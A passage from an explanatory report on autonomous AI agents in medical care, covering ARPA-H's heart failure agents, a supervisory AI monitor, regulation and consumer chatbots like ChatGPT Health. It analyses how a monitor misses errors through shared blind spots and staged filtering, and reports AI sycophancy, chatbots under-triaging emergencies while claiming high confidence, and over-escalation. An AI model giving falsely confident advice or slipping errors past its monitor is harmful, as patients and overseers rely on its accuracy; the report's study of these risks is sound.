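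The most detailed plan is ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), which invited teams to apply. It requires the agent to call the care team when a patient needs an urgent response. The supervisory agent can also send a decision to a clinician if the decision looks too risky or uncertain. Each health system sets the other limits, and ARPA-H asks it to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. The same agent might therefore be allowed to raise a beta-blocker dose on its own at one hospital but need a clinician's approval at another.

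Some cases will be hard to place on either side of that line. Suppose a patient's blood pressure has dropped to 95 and she feels dizzy. Reducing any of her heart drugs may leave her less protected. If she has also lost weight and seems dehydrated, the agent could reduce the diuretic under a protocol. If not, the choice depends partly on how much dizziness she will accept for a better chance of staying out of hospital, and a clinician should discuss that with her.

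ARPA-H describes the supervisor's overarching goal as moving beyond the present arrangement, in which clinicians review an AI's output before anything happens to the patient. It told applicants that "more automation is preferred", and Apadula reports that the amendment made automation a primary criterion for choosing teams. This preference follows from the shortage of cardiologists, since an agent that needed a cardiologist's signature for every dose would do little for a county without one. But it also means that a second program, the supervisor, would take over much of the approval role. In a media statement quoted by Fierce Healthcare, John Whyte of the AMA supported wider access to heart care but warned that autonomous AI "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety".

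### Three designs for the same job

The three companies give the language model different amounts of authority. UpDoc, the company behind the insulin assistant, gives it the least. The model talks with the patient, and a separate system of rules built by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent can carry it out. If the model proposed a higher dose of a drug that raises potassium and the patient's potassium was already high, the rules could block the increase.

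Such rules are harder to write for heart failure than for basal insulin. If three of the four drugs can each be at one of four levels (none, low, medium or full dose) and the fourth is either on or off, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 combinations. If blood pressure, potassium and kidney function can each be low, normal or high, that gives 27 possible sets of readings for each drug combination, or 3,456 situations in total. Clinicians wouldn't write a rule for each, but they have to decide in advance which drug to reduce first when either of two could be causing a problem.

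Atman Health combines a clinical decision engine, based on medical evidence, with language models that patients talk to by voice. As the conversation proceeds, the system chooses the questions most likely to be useful for each patient. ARPA-H's *Safety-First Autonomous Cardiovascular Care*, the entry for Atman's award, uses the term "hybrid deterministic-agentic architecture". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same inputs, so clinicians can test it more easily than a language model. The flexible questioning is harder to test, because the engine can't take account of a symptom the patient was never asked about.

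Tempus starts with monitoring. It plans to extend Olivia, its app for patients, to follow health records and home heart rate monitors continuously and run a deeper analysis after any meaningful change. The agent would then manage symptoms, medicines, rehabilitation exercises and appointments. This design could catch a problem the patient hasn't noticed, but it may do worse with a slow decline in which no single day looks unusual. Tempus cites software that has screened more than 2.7 million cardiology patients for gaps in care, and three FDA-cleared products that analyse heart tracings. Tempus therefore has experience with records and signals, but managing four drugs over months is a different task.

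ARPA-H has published only short descriptions of the designs, so it is too early to rank them. UpDoc's design has the clearest protection against a dangerous order, provided the model passes on the patient's answers correctly.

### Stanford's supervisory agent

A supervisory agent is a second AI system that monitors a clinical agent's recommendations for danger. In ADVOCATE, it would assess the patient's messages and the clinical agent's output, estimate risk and uncertainty, and either let an action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning got worse, the supervisor could stop it and switch it to a "safe mode". Warraich expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the heart failure agents. ARPA-H also wants it to work for other diseases, so that hospitals can later use it with other agents.

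Stanford University's design has three stages, each using more computing power than the one before. The first filters outliers, such as a diuretic dose ten times the usual one. The second applies rules, for instance against raising spironolactone when potassium is above 5.5. The third is an auditing agent that researches the case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. If the heart failure agent had written that a patient's kidney function was stable, a clinician could see which test results supported or contradicted that. (The examples here are illustrations, since Stanford's actual rules are not public.)

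This order saves money and time, but it could let ordinary-looking errors through. Doubling a small beta-blocker dose, for example, is not an outlier and usually breaks no rules, but it could be wrong for a patient who fainted yesterday. If only suspicious cases go on to the third stage, this one would not be audited. ARPA-H also wants the supervisor to respond in under a second by the end of the second year, and a thorough audit will probably take longer. A dose change can wait a few minutes for the audit, but someone with chest pain needs an immediate reply.

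### When both systems make the same mistake

A supervisor only helps if it catches errors the clinical agent misses. ARPA-H therefore requires the two systems to be technically independent, with separate development and training, partly to limit "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree. But ARPA-H also rules out building a foundation model (the large general model underneath an agent) from scratch, so Stanford and the three companies will adapt existing models, perhaps the same one. They will also draw on the same health systems' records and many of the same guidelines. Both systems will also miss a fact that isn't in the data, such as that the patient stopped taking her tablets last week.

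The effect can be large. Let e be the share of the agent's proposals that are seriously wrong, c the share of those errors that the supervisor is bound to share, and m the share of the remaining errors that it misses. Then:

share of proposals with an undetected serious error = e × (c + (1 − c) × m)

ARPA-H's original targets included a serious error rate below 3% after two years, but didn't specify whether that meant 3% of actions, conversations or patients. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed drug changes are seriously wrong, and the supervisor catches 95% of errors that don't come from blind spots it shares with the agent. If they share no blind spots, it would miss one or two errors. If shared blind spots cause a fifth of the errors, it would miss all 6 of those and about one of the other 24. Raising its detection rate for the other errors to 99% would only reduce the total missed from about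 7 to about 6.

Information from other sources would help more. The supervisor could check pharmacy records to see whether the patient had collected her tablets, or a nurse could phone a few patients each week whose cases neither system had flagged. Tests of the supervisor should also include cases the heart failure agent got wrong with confidence, because testing it only on random errors would make the pair look safer than it is.

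### A day's escalations from 1,000 patients

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 heart failure patients, the agent checks on all of them every day, and on an average day 10 need a clinician's attention. The figures below are invented. They assume that the agent unnecessarily escalates 15%, 5% or 1% of the other 990 patients, depending on how cautious it is, and that a nurse needs ten minutes for each case.

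| Agent's setting | Patients in need who are escalated | Patients in need who are missed | Unnecessary escalations | Total | Nurse time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 10 | 0 | 149 | 159 | 26.5 hours |
| Moderate | 9 | 1 | 50 | 59 | 9.8 hours |
| Reluctant | 7 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 2.8 hours |

With the moderate setting, only about one escalation in seven is necessary, and handling them all takes more than one nurse's full day, seven days a week. If the clinic can handle only 50 cases a day, the queue grows by 9 each day. After a week, 63 patients are waiting, more than a day's work. A nurse who takes cases in order of arrival might then reach a patient with worsening breathlessness a day late, even though the agent escalated her case on time.

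If the agent misses a patient who is getting worse, it can catch the problem the next day, since it checks daily. This helps when the miss came from a one-time error, such as a weight taken in heavy clothes, but not when the cause persists, such as a broken scale or a patient who always answers that she feels fine.

ARPA-H's original target was appropriate triage in more than 95% of cases by the end of the second year. A single percentage would be misleading for this clinic's patients, because an agent that never escalated anyone would score 99%. The very cautious agent, which misses nobody, would score 85%, the moderate one 94.9%, and the reluctant one 98.7%. The evaluators can avoid this problem by including many more urgent cases in the test, or by reporting missed patients and unnecessary escalations separately.

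A clinic can also reduce the nurse's workload without missing more patients. The agent could ask a patient to weigh herself again and answer two more questions before it escalates her case. If that resolved 30 of the 50 unnecessary cases, the total would fall to 29 and the nurse's time to under five hours. The extra questions must not delay emergency care, so the agent should immediately tell a patient with severe chest pain to call an ambulance.

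Each escalation also has to reach the right person. A pharmacist can handle a raised potassium result and a nurse a small weight gain, while a choice between two heart drugs may need a cardiologist. ARPA-H plans to test whether the supervisor can judge these assignments and how well it summarises cases for the team. A useful summary would include the reason for the escalation, the recent readings, the current doses and how long the patient can safely wait. The clinic also needs a rule for when nobody responds in that time.

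The supervisor also adds to clinicians' work. If it wrongly held back 3% of the agent's 1,000 daily messages, clinicians would have 30 more cases to read. It would be worse if the supervisor shut the agent down into safe mode on a Saturday night, because the clinic might then have to look after all 1,000 patients with staff it had hired for 59 escalations.

Rural clinics will have the most trouble with this. The agent can identify a patient who needs an examination, blood test or heart scan, but can't do any of them. In a county without a cardiologist, someone has to arrange in advance who will take the call and where the patient will go.

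### Budget, deadlines and trials

ARPA-H describes ADVOCATE as a four-year, $62.7 million programme and has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. Tempus can receive up to $9.5 million and Kaiser Permanente, the Californian health system and insurer, up to $16 million over three years. ARPA-H estimates that the programme, if it succeeds, will save $28 billion a year in heart failure alone. In its January announcement, the agency had put the savings at $55 billion for all cardiovascular disease. The $28 billion works out at up to $4,700 a year for every American with heart failure, including those who would never use the agent. ARPA-H didn't publish a calculation with either figure, and no trial has yet shown any saving.

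The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently. Under the original timetable, it would test them on artificial patient data after nine months and with human users after 21 months, comparing them with cardiologists. ARPA-H can drop teams after each round. The agents must be no worse than cardiologists, within a set margin, at diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy.

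The companies must apply to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts, but in the original timetable the large randomised trials begin only after month 24. The first applications will therefore probably rely on simulated patients and smaller clinical studies, and the FDA may have to decide before anyone knows whether the agents keep patients out of hospital.

Kaiser Permanente plans to test the agents on existing records, then use the accurate ones in its clinics "with appropriate cardiologist oversight". After a pilot, it will run a randomised trial of about 2,500 patients in up to 21 medical centres in northern California. Half of the patients and their doctors will have the agent's help with treatment decisions, and the rest will have usual care with standard decision tools. This is a much more modest use of AI than ARPA-H's autonomous agent, so a good result would show that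 the agent helps doctors, but not whether it can safely change drugs without them.

The trial is large enough to detect a substantial benefit. If 20% of patients with usual care were hospitalised for heart failure during the trial, a comparison with 1,250 patients in each group would have a good chance of detecting a fall to between 15 and 16%. It could easily miss a smaller benefit. Doctors who treat patients in both groups might also apply what they learn from the agent to everyone, which would shrink the difference between the groups. In ARPA-H's original plan, this last phase lasts only 15 months, so it will provide little evidence about care over many years.

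The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) leads the other test through SYMPHONY, a group that includes the American Heart Association, five large health systems and rural clinics. Manesh Patel, the cardiologist who leads the project, describes AI in medicine as having "great promise but little proof". The group will evaluate the agents and their supervisor on two widely used health record systems, with the association's patient registries as a benchmark. An agent that works well at Kaiser Permanente, which runs its own clinics, pharmacies and insurance, may do worse at a rural clinic whose patients get care from several unconnected providers.

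### Where the FDA draws the line

A 2016 US statute exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from being classed as a medical device. The FDA explains how it applies the exemption in guidance revised in January 2026. The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as test results and guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the reasons for them independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

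When a patient's weight is rising, a program could qualify for the exemption if it shows her nurse the weights, the latest potassium result and the guideline, then suggests two possible diuretic doses with reasons. If the program tells the patient herself to take an extra tablet, it fails the third condition. If it changes the prescription without a clinician, it is well outside decision support, however good its explanation.

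The January revision relaxed the rules somewhat. The FDA had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But the exemption depends on what the software is designed to do, and a nurse with 59 escalations may have no time to review the reasons for each recommendation.

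ARPA-H expects the FDA to regulate the agent's prescribing, but lists nutrition support, virtual exercise therapy and help with finding care as functions outside the device rules. It also lists "medication management", which presumably means tasks such as reminders. The boundary between regulated and unregulated functions will need care, because advice to drink less or eat less salt can matter a good deal to someone on a high dose of diuretics.

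The supervisor is to take a different regulatory route, as a "Medical Device Development Tool". The FDA qualifies such tools for measuring how well devices work, so developers can use them without having to justify them each time. Stanford's system would go well beyond measurement by blocking treatment decisions in live care.

### How Medicare might pay

Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, has usually paid for particular services, such as an appointment or a month of remote monitoring. In July 2026 it began ACCESS, a ten-year test of a different way to pay for chronic care supported by technology. An organisation receives a fixed recurring payment for managing a patient's condition and earns the full amount only if enough of its patients reach measured goals, such as lower blood pressure. The organisation must have a doctor as its clinical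 director, but it can choose how much of the work to give to software.

When Medicare announced ACCESS in December 2025, the conditions it listed included high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and disease of the arteries, but not heart failure. Many heart failure patients have one of the listed conditions and could perhaps join that way, but the payment would then depend on goals for that other condition. ADVOCATE's trials are meant to collect cost data that could help Medicare decide how to pay for heart failure agents.

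The FDA announced a linked pilot, TEMPO, under which it may let selected companies supply digital devices to ACCESS patients while those companies collect the evidence for authorisation. Some agents for other chronic illnesses could therefore reach Medicare patients sooner and with less testing than ADVOCATE's.

A fixed payment removes the need for an appointment each time a dose changes, so it suits an agent that makes small adjustments every week or two. But the clinic earns nothing extra for answering an escalation. In the example, the clinic could save seven hours of nursing a day by switching from the moderate setting to the reluctant one, and two more patients who need care would go unnoticed each day. Payment goals based on average blood pressure might never reveal these missed patients, so Medicare would also need to count emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths.

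## Health assistants that patients use on their own

A doctor would have to prescribe the ADVOCATE heart failure agents, but adults in the United States can already connect their medical records to ChatGPT on their own. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). No clinician has to request this use or see the answers, so patients take on several jobs that a clinic would otherwise do.

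### What ChatGPT Health can read, remember and do

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced the service on 7 January as a separate space within ChatGPT. A limited group of users tried it first, and more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside that space, so when OpenAI opened the service to American adults in July, it let ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation. The company now calls the service "Health in ChatGPT", but researchers tested it as "ChatGPT Health".

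ChatGPT users can connect records from supported American hospitals and from two private companies, One Medical and Function Health, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. They can also share data that their phones collect from watches and fitness apps. ChatGPT can then compare a new blood test with earlier ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment or prepare questions for the next one. It can also send an unprompted update when a new record arrives or when it detects a new trend in the phone data.

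ChatGPT keeps a health profile of the user's illnesses, medicines and family history, and it can save memories from conversations. If a user mentions that she wants to sleep better because she starts work early, ChatGPT can take that goal into account later. This is part of what Lin and colleagues wanted from an agent's memory, but OpenAI doesn't describe a way to record what would count as meeting the goal or when someone should check on progress.

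The assistant can read far more than it can change. It can't edit a hospital's records, and the help page mentions no way to book a visit or request a renewal. That may change with "dots", which OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes as assistants that take on continuing tasks. With the user's approval, a dot can log in to a website or pay for a purchase, and OpenAI is now adding health data to dots. The company's examples involve internet bills and apartments, but dots might also be able to book medical appointments, since patients make many of these through websites.

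OpenAI says the service supports medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and it tells users with urgent symptoms to get immediate help. But a person who asks on a Saturday whether her chest pain can wait until Monday may still take the answer as medical advice.

Assistants that belong to a clinic can handle some requests that ChatGPT Health apparently can't, but they may have little information about care the patient gets elsewhere. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who messaged a friendly clinic representative called Jennifer about refills and an appointment. When the patient arrived and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. These assistants also act on the clinic's behalf. Campos and colleagues worry that models trained by health systems could put savings ahead of care, whereas patients may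 come to see an assistant they chose as their own.

### The Mount Sinai test

In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published in *Nature Medicine* what they describe as the first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health. They wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. Three doctors decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers ran every case in 16 versions, for a total of 960 answers. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether somebody played down the symptoms, and obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance.

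ChatGPT Health had to assign each case one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In 52% of the emergencies, it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised the patient to wait. It also advised more care than patients needed, sending about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026).

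Race, gender and access to care had no significant effect on the advice, but Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care when symptoms were played down. If 5% of answers would have been less urgent anyway, that odds ratio would raise the share to about 38%, a large increase in risk but not an elevenfold one. The effect of playing down symptoms is worrying for ordinary use because people often do this themselves or repeat a relative's opinion that it is probably nothing.

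The test also found that messages directing users to the 988 crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. A separate test, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. Almost 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots judged less urgent than they were. Users therefore can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to tell good advice from bad.

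### How much the test format mattered

The 52% rests on very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the released data and found that only four of the 60 cases had "emergency department now" as the single correct answer. Two were asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up dangerously in the blood. Each case had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers. ChatGPT Health undertriaged the patient in 33 of them, and 28 of those 33 were asthma cases.

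The researchers, most of them at Macquarie University in Sydney, then gave the original cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it isn't available in their region. The Mount Sinai prompt required a single letter from A to D and did not allow questions to the patient. The researchers compared this format with ordinary written answers, and with cases rewritten the way a patient might describe them.

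| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 21% |

In the third row, every answer counted as undertriage had been scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". In the cases without measurements, most of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, but the scale had no level for such advice. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report. A doctor who reviewed a small sample judged 20 of 23 answers safe. The doctor also disagreed that the patient in the asthma case without measurements, who could still speak in full sentences, had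 to go to hospital at once.

These are good reasons not to quote 52% as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses in daily life. But format doesn't explain all the missed emergencies. One asthma case included objective measurements, and with the original prompt all six models sent that patient to the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health undertriaged the same case in 13 of its 16 versions, including the reference version that the six models had received. Something in the product, or in the model it used in early 2026, made it perform worse than the models in the retest.

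Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had to revise their conclusion. An earlier version of their paper, based on 17 cases they had written with AI, found that models did better when patients wrote naturally. With the original cases, models did slightly worse with natural wording and free-text answers. The researchers now claim only that the format changes the measured result, and they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring.

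OpenAI has since replaced the underlying models. By its own assessment, GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users get, is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions.

### Verily's assistant and the cases doctors disagree on

The Personal Health Assistant, an app from the American health technology company Verily, interviews adults about new symptoms and recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) reports the results of testing the app on 772 invented patients played by an AI program. Panels of five doctors voted on how urgent each case was. Verily set limits on the app's error rates before the test, and the app would pass only if the whole plausible range of each rate was below its limit.

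| Error | Limit | All cases | Cases where all five doctors agreed | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case sent to less urgent care | 5% | 28 of 406 (6.9%) | 3 of 312 (1.0%) | 25 of 94 (27%) |
| Non-urgent case sent to self-care | 15% | 56 of 305 (18.4%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) | 52 of 213 (24%) |
| Case sent to more urgent care than needed | 30% | 40 of 364 (11.0%) | 1 of 97 (1.0%) | 39 of 267 (15%) |

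The assistant met the standard for overtriage (last row) but not for either kind of undertriage. Nearly all the errors are in the final column, which is calculated from the other two and consists mostly of cases on which the doctors disagreed. The assistant rarely erred on clear cases, but it missed about a quarter of the urgent cases that were harder to judge, where patients most need help. The "correct" answer in those cases is uncertain because it is only the doctors' most common vote. Verily counted ties as the more urgent option, but reversing that rule still left urgent undertriage at 5.6%.

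The overall rates would differ among real users, because more than half of the test cases were urgent. If 50 of every 1,000 real users had an urgent problem and the assistant missed the same 6.9%, it would send three or four of them to less urgent care than they needed. The assistant also did less well at choosing laboratory and other tests, which long-term care involves more often. Doctors approved of 77% of these suggestions, compared with 94% of its advice on when to seek further help.

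Verily deserves credit for publishing a result in which its product failed. The tested version ran on a small OpenAI model and used a prepared medical history instead of retrieving real records, so the study does not show how well the app would work with incomplete records.

### What people tell an assistant

Simulated patients answer from a complete description of their case, but real patients may not know which facts matter. Patwardhan mentions SymptomAI, a study in which members of the public described their symptoms to a program. The program's list of possible diagnoses was more accurate when it interviewed people than when they led the conversation, which suggests that people need to be asked the right questions.

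General chatbots don't consistently ask patients questions. In the Australian retest, 37% of free-text answers included a question to the patient, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. The retest allowed only one message from the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with several scripted exchanges the most important missing experiment, because it would show whether an assistant corrects its advice after the patient answers.

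A British study of ordinary chatbots also found that they triaged real users incorrectly most of the time, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Its design differed from Mount Sinai's, so the two error rates aren't comparable. AMIE usually got the information it needed from real patients in Boston, but it led the interview and a doctor watched.

Even accurate advice helps only if the patient follows it, and researchers know less about whether patients do. The Stanford insulin trial tracked this, but its patients had a clinic that could see their readings. When someone asks ChatGPT about a swollen leg at home, there is no comparable record of what they do next.

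### The patient advocates' case

Hugo Campos, a patient advocate with a genetic heart condition, looks after his elderly father. When his father developed a severe itchy rash, the first available dermatology appointment was months away. Campos downloaded his father's clinic notes and blood results and gave them, with photographs, to several chatbots. They suggested that the rash was linked to his father's chronic kidney disease. Campos put together a plan of dietary changes, cooler and less frequent showers, moisturiser and steroid cream. He had the chatbots translate it into Portuguese so that his father could take part in the decision. He also compared the chatbots' answers, searched online and emailed medical professionals.

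The rash improved greatly within ten days. Campos and colleagues say the chatbots helped correct an imbalance of knowledge and power between patient and clinician. The improvement doesn't prove that the kidney explanation was right, because moisturiser and steroid cream relieve many itchy rashes, and some clear up without treatment. Campos was also an unusually skilled user who knew how to get the records and didn't rely on a single answer.

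His case for these assistants doesn't depend on their ability to diagnose. Patients and families already use chatbots to prepare for appointments and to understand consent forms and letters from insurers. One early user quoted by OpenAI, who has several overlapping health problems, said ChatGPT gave them better language for talking to doctors and trainers. OpenAI chose that quotation for its own announcement, so it shows a possible benefit but not how common it is. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the Mount Sinai study, also told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to healthcare is limited.

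An assistant can also help patients find mistakes in their records. OpenAI warns that a medicine may remain listed after the user has stopped taking it. Often only the patient knows they have stopped, and a clear list makes the error easier to spot. But correcting the list in ChatGPT changes only ChatGPT's copy. Unless the patient also asks the hospital to correct its record, the next doctor or clinical agent will work from the wrong list, and the patient may believe the error is already fixed.

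Advocates' strongest argument is that these assistants could help patients get care the health system has missed. The 58-year-old man in the prevention example might wait years for his practice to notice his cholesterol. An assistant that read the result could suggest that he ask about his ten-year risk at his next visit. Campos and colleagues expect future agents to also request renewals and contest an insurer's refusal to pay. None of these benefits has the kind of trial evidence that exists for insulin pumps, and a prompt to see a doctor does little for someone who can't get an appointment.

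### Unequal access and weaker privacy

The people whom the health system serves worst may also benefit least from these tools. Campos and colleagues write that a user needs internet access, enough medical and numerical knowledge to question an answer, and often good English, although chatbots can translate. Users also have to pay for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI calls its strongest model for health. The connected service is available only in the United States, and patients whose clinics aren't among the supported providers have to upload documents themselves.

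Health data lose some legal protection when a patient moves them to a consumer service. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers organisations such as hospitals and insurers. It doesn't protect a blood test result that a patient shares with a consumer chatbot, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology explains in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), so the company's own rules matter more. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) says the company doesn't sell users' data. The notice allows a limited number of staff and contractors to see health data to improve the safety of OpenAI's models, unless the user opts out, and permits disclosure where the law requires it.

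Those rules can change quickly. In July, OpenAI said it would not train its models on conversations that used connected health data, regardless of the user's settings. According to the newer help page, OpenAI still does not train on the connected records themselves, but the user's general setting now determines whether it can train on conversations that refer to them. ChatGPT also asked permission by default before using the data in July, but the default is now to "allow low-risk actions", which appears to mean fewer requests. A patient who connected her records in the summer would need to check her settings again.

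### Advice the clinician never sees

ChatGPT Health has no automatic way to send a conversation to the patient's doctor. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT about her dizziness and reads in its reply that her blood pressure tablets could be the cause. She stops taking them without telling anyone. Two weeks later her doctor measures a high reading, assumes the dose is too low and doubles it. If she follows the new prescription, her blood pressure may fall too far. This could happen even if ChatGPT's explanation was correct, because the doctor didn't know she had stopped taking the tablets.

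The simplest remedy is for patients to bring the chatbot's advice to the appointment and for clinicians to ask about it. Patients may hesitate to share it. Campos and colleagues cite a study from outside healthcare in which people judged others less cooperative when they suspected them of using AI to write their replies. It is unknown whether the same happens between patients and doctors. A short summary of the conversation would probably help more than a long transcript, especially if it included what the patient asked, what she has already changed, and which facts came from her record rather than from the chatbot.

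### The work left to the patient

Patients may have to do a lot alone, as the retest's ketoacidosis case without measurements shows. The models typically replied that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis. They told the patient to check her glucose and ketones (acids that build up when insulin is lacking), to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or she couldn't check them. This is a reasonable first reply, and a nurse on the phone might start the same way.

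A nurse would then wait for the patient to report her readings. With an assistant, the patient has to describe her symptoms accurately, find her meter, interpret the reading and decide whether it is bad enough to leave home at two in the morning. She may be vomiting or confused while she does this. If she falls asleep, nobody calls her back. ChatGPT might detect a change in her connected data the next day, but OpenAI describes no arrangement for contacting a clinician on her behalf. ARPA-H, by contrast, requires its heart failure agent to call the care team.

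The patient has almost every role in this kind of care. She sets the goal, possibly without knowing that her treatments could conflict or that other goals are realistic. ChatGPT proposes what to do, and she both approves the proposal and acts on it, although she is usually less able than a clinician to spot mistakes. She also has to monitor the result, with some help from the assistant if her devices measure the relevant outcome. Responsibility for harm is the least clear role, because OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor who never saw the advice had no chance to correct it.

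Using an assistant to prepare questions or understand a letter requires little of the patient, and she can check the result with her doctor at the next appointment. But if she uses it to decide whether to stay at home with worsening symptoms, a mistake may become obvious only when it is too late to correct. The Mount Sinai researchers advise people with chest pain, breathlessness, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state to seek medical care directly instead of relying on a chatbot. People can follow that advice only if they recognise their symptoms as serious, and many turn to an assistant because they aren't sure.

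## An older patient whose conditions call for conflicting treatments

Margaret, an invented patient, is 82 and lives alone. She has heart failure, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, and she has fallen twice in three months. Above all, she wants to stay in her own home and not fall again. She takes seven drugs: ramipril, bisoprolol and the diuretic furosemide for her heart, metformin and gliclazide for diabetes, atorvastatin for cholesterol, and zopiclone, a sleeping tablet she has used for years.

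Most of the agents described so far follow guidelines or protocols for one illness at a time. Margaret's treatments can work against each other, so somebody has to decide which outcomes matter most.

### An agent with two targets

Suppose a clinic gives an agent two targets for Margaret, a systolic blood pressure below 130 and an HbA1c below 7%. Her home blood pressure reading is 148 and her HbA1c is 7.8%, so the agent adds amlodipine to lower her blood pressure and linagliptin to lower her HbA1c. Linagliptin rarely causes low blood sugar by itself, but it raises the risk in someone who already takes gliclazide, and kidney disease raises it further.

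Three weeks later her ankles are swollen. Amlodipine often causes this, but so does heart failure, and the agent responds by increasing her furosemide. Margaret now takes nine drugs and gets up twice a night to urinate. Her blood pressure drops when she stands, and she falls in the hallway.

Doctors also make this mistake, which they call a prescribing cascade, when they treat one drug's side effect as a new problem and prescribe another drug for it. An agent that checks on her every day could go through the same steps faster.

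| Finding | Agent with two targets | Plan based on her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure 148 sitting, 118 standing | Uses the sitting reading and adds amlodipine | Adds nothing and looks for the cause of the drop |
| HbA1c 7.8% | Adds linagliptin | Reduces or stops gliclazide and accepts a somewhat higher HbA1c |
| Swollen ankles | Raises furosemide | Asks which drug is new before changing the diuretic |
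| Years of zopiclone | Does nothing, because neither target involves sleep | Reduces it slowly, because sleeping tablets make falls more likely |
| Heart failure drugs | Continues them | Mostly continues them, because worse heart failure would put her in hospital |

The fourth row may matter most for her falls, and an agent with these two targets has no reason to look at it.

Her goal doesn't always favour fewer drugs. A clinician might replace gliclazide with an SGLT2 inhibitor, which lowers glucose, treats heart failure and protects the kidneys, but would make her urinate more. Treating high blood pressure may also serve her goal, because it causes strokes, and a stroke could suddenly leave her unable to live at home. Stopping drugs needs care too, because if her doctor stopped three at once and she became breathless, nobody would know which one she had needed.

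### What happens when a doctor follows every guideline

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, worked through a similar case, using an invented 79-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. They combined every recommendation from the guidelines for her five illnesses into the simplest and cheapest plan they could. When the guidelines gave a choice, the researchers picked generic drugs with the fewest daily doses and the least potential for harm.

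She still needed 12 drugs in 19 doses a day, at five different times. The drugs would have cost her $406 a month without insurance. She also had 14 other tasks, such as exercise and diet. Some of the advice conflicted. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline warned that some patients with advanced nerve damage in their feet should avoid it.

Boyd and colleagues also reviewed the guidelines for nine common chronic diseases. Only four addressed older people with several illnesses, and none discussed the total burden of treatment on patients or their families. Only the diabetes guideline compared the patient's life expectancy with the time a treatment takes to work. The same comparison matters for Margaret's statin, since she has fewer years to benefit from it than the 58-year-old man in the prevention example.

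The guidelines are more than twenty years old, and some newer ones say more about frailty and multiple illnesses. The exercise shows only what a plan would contain, since no real patient followed it. But it still describes well what an agent would produce if its developers gave it a library of guidelines and scored it on following them. Steinman (2016), in *Managing Medications In Clinically Complex Elders*, reports that nearly 20% of people over 65 who live at home take ten or more drugs, a number that doctors can easily reach by following guidelines for a few conditions.

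Boyd and colleagues worried most about payment. If insurers reward doctors for meeting single-disease targets, a doctor who leaves Margaret's blood pressure at 148 for good reasons appears to be giving poor care. Medicare's outcome-based ACCESS payments could give whoever configures the agent the same incentive to meet such targets.

### Trials that started from patients' priorities

Mary Tinetti, a geriatrician at Yale, and colleagues developed an alternative called Patient Priorities Care. A trained clinic staff member asks the patient what she most wants from her health and which treatments she finds helpful or too much trouble. The clinicians then decide with her what to start, stop or continue, and judge each change by whether it brings her closer to her goal.

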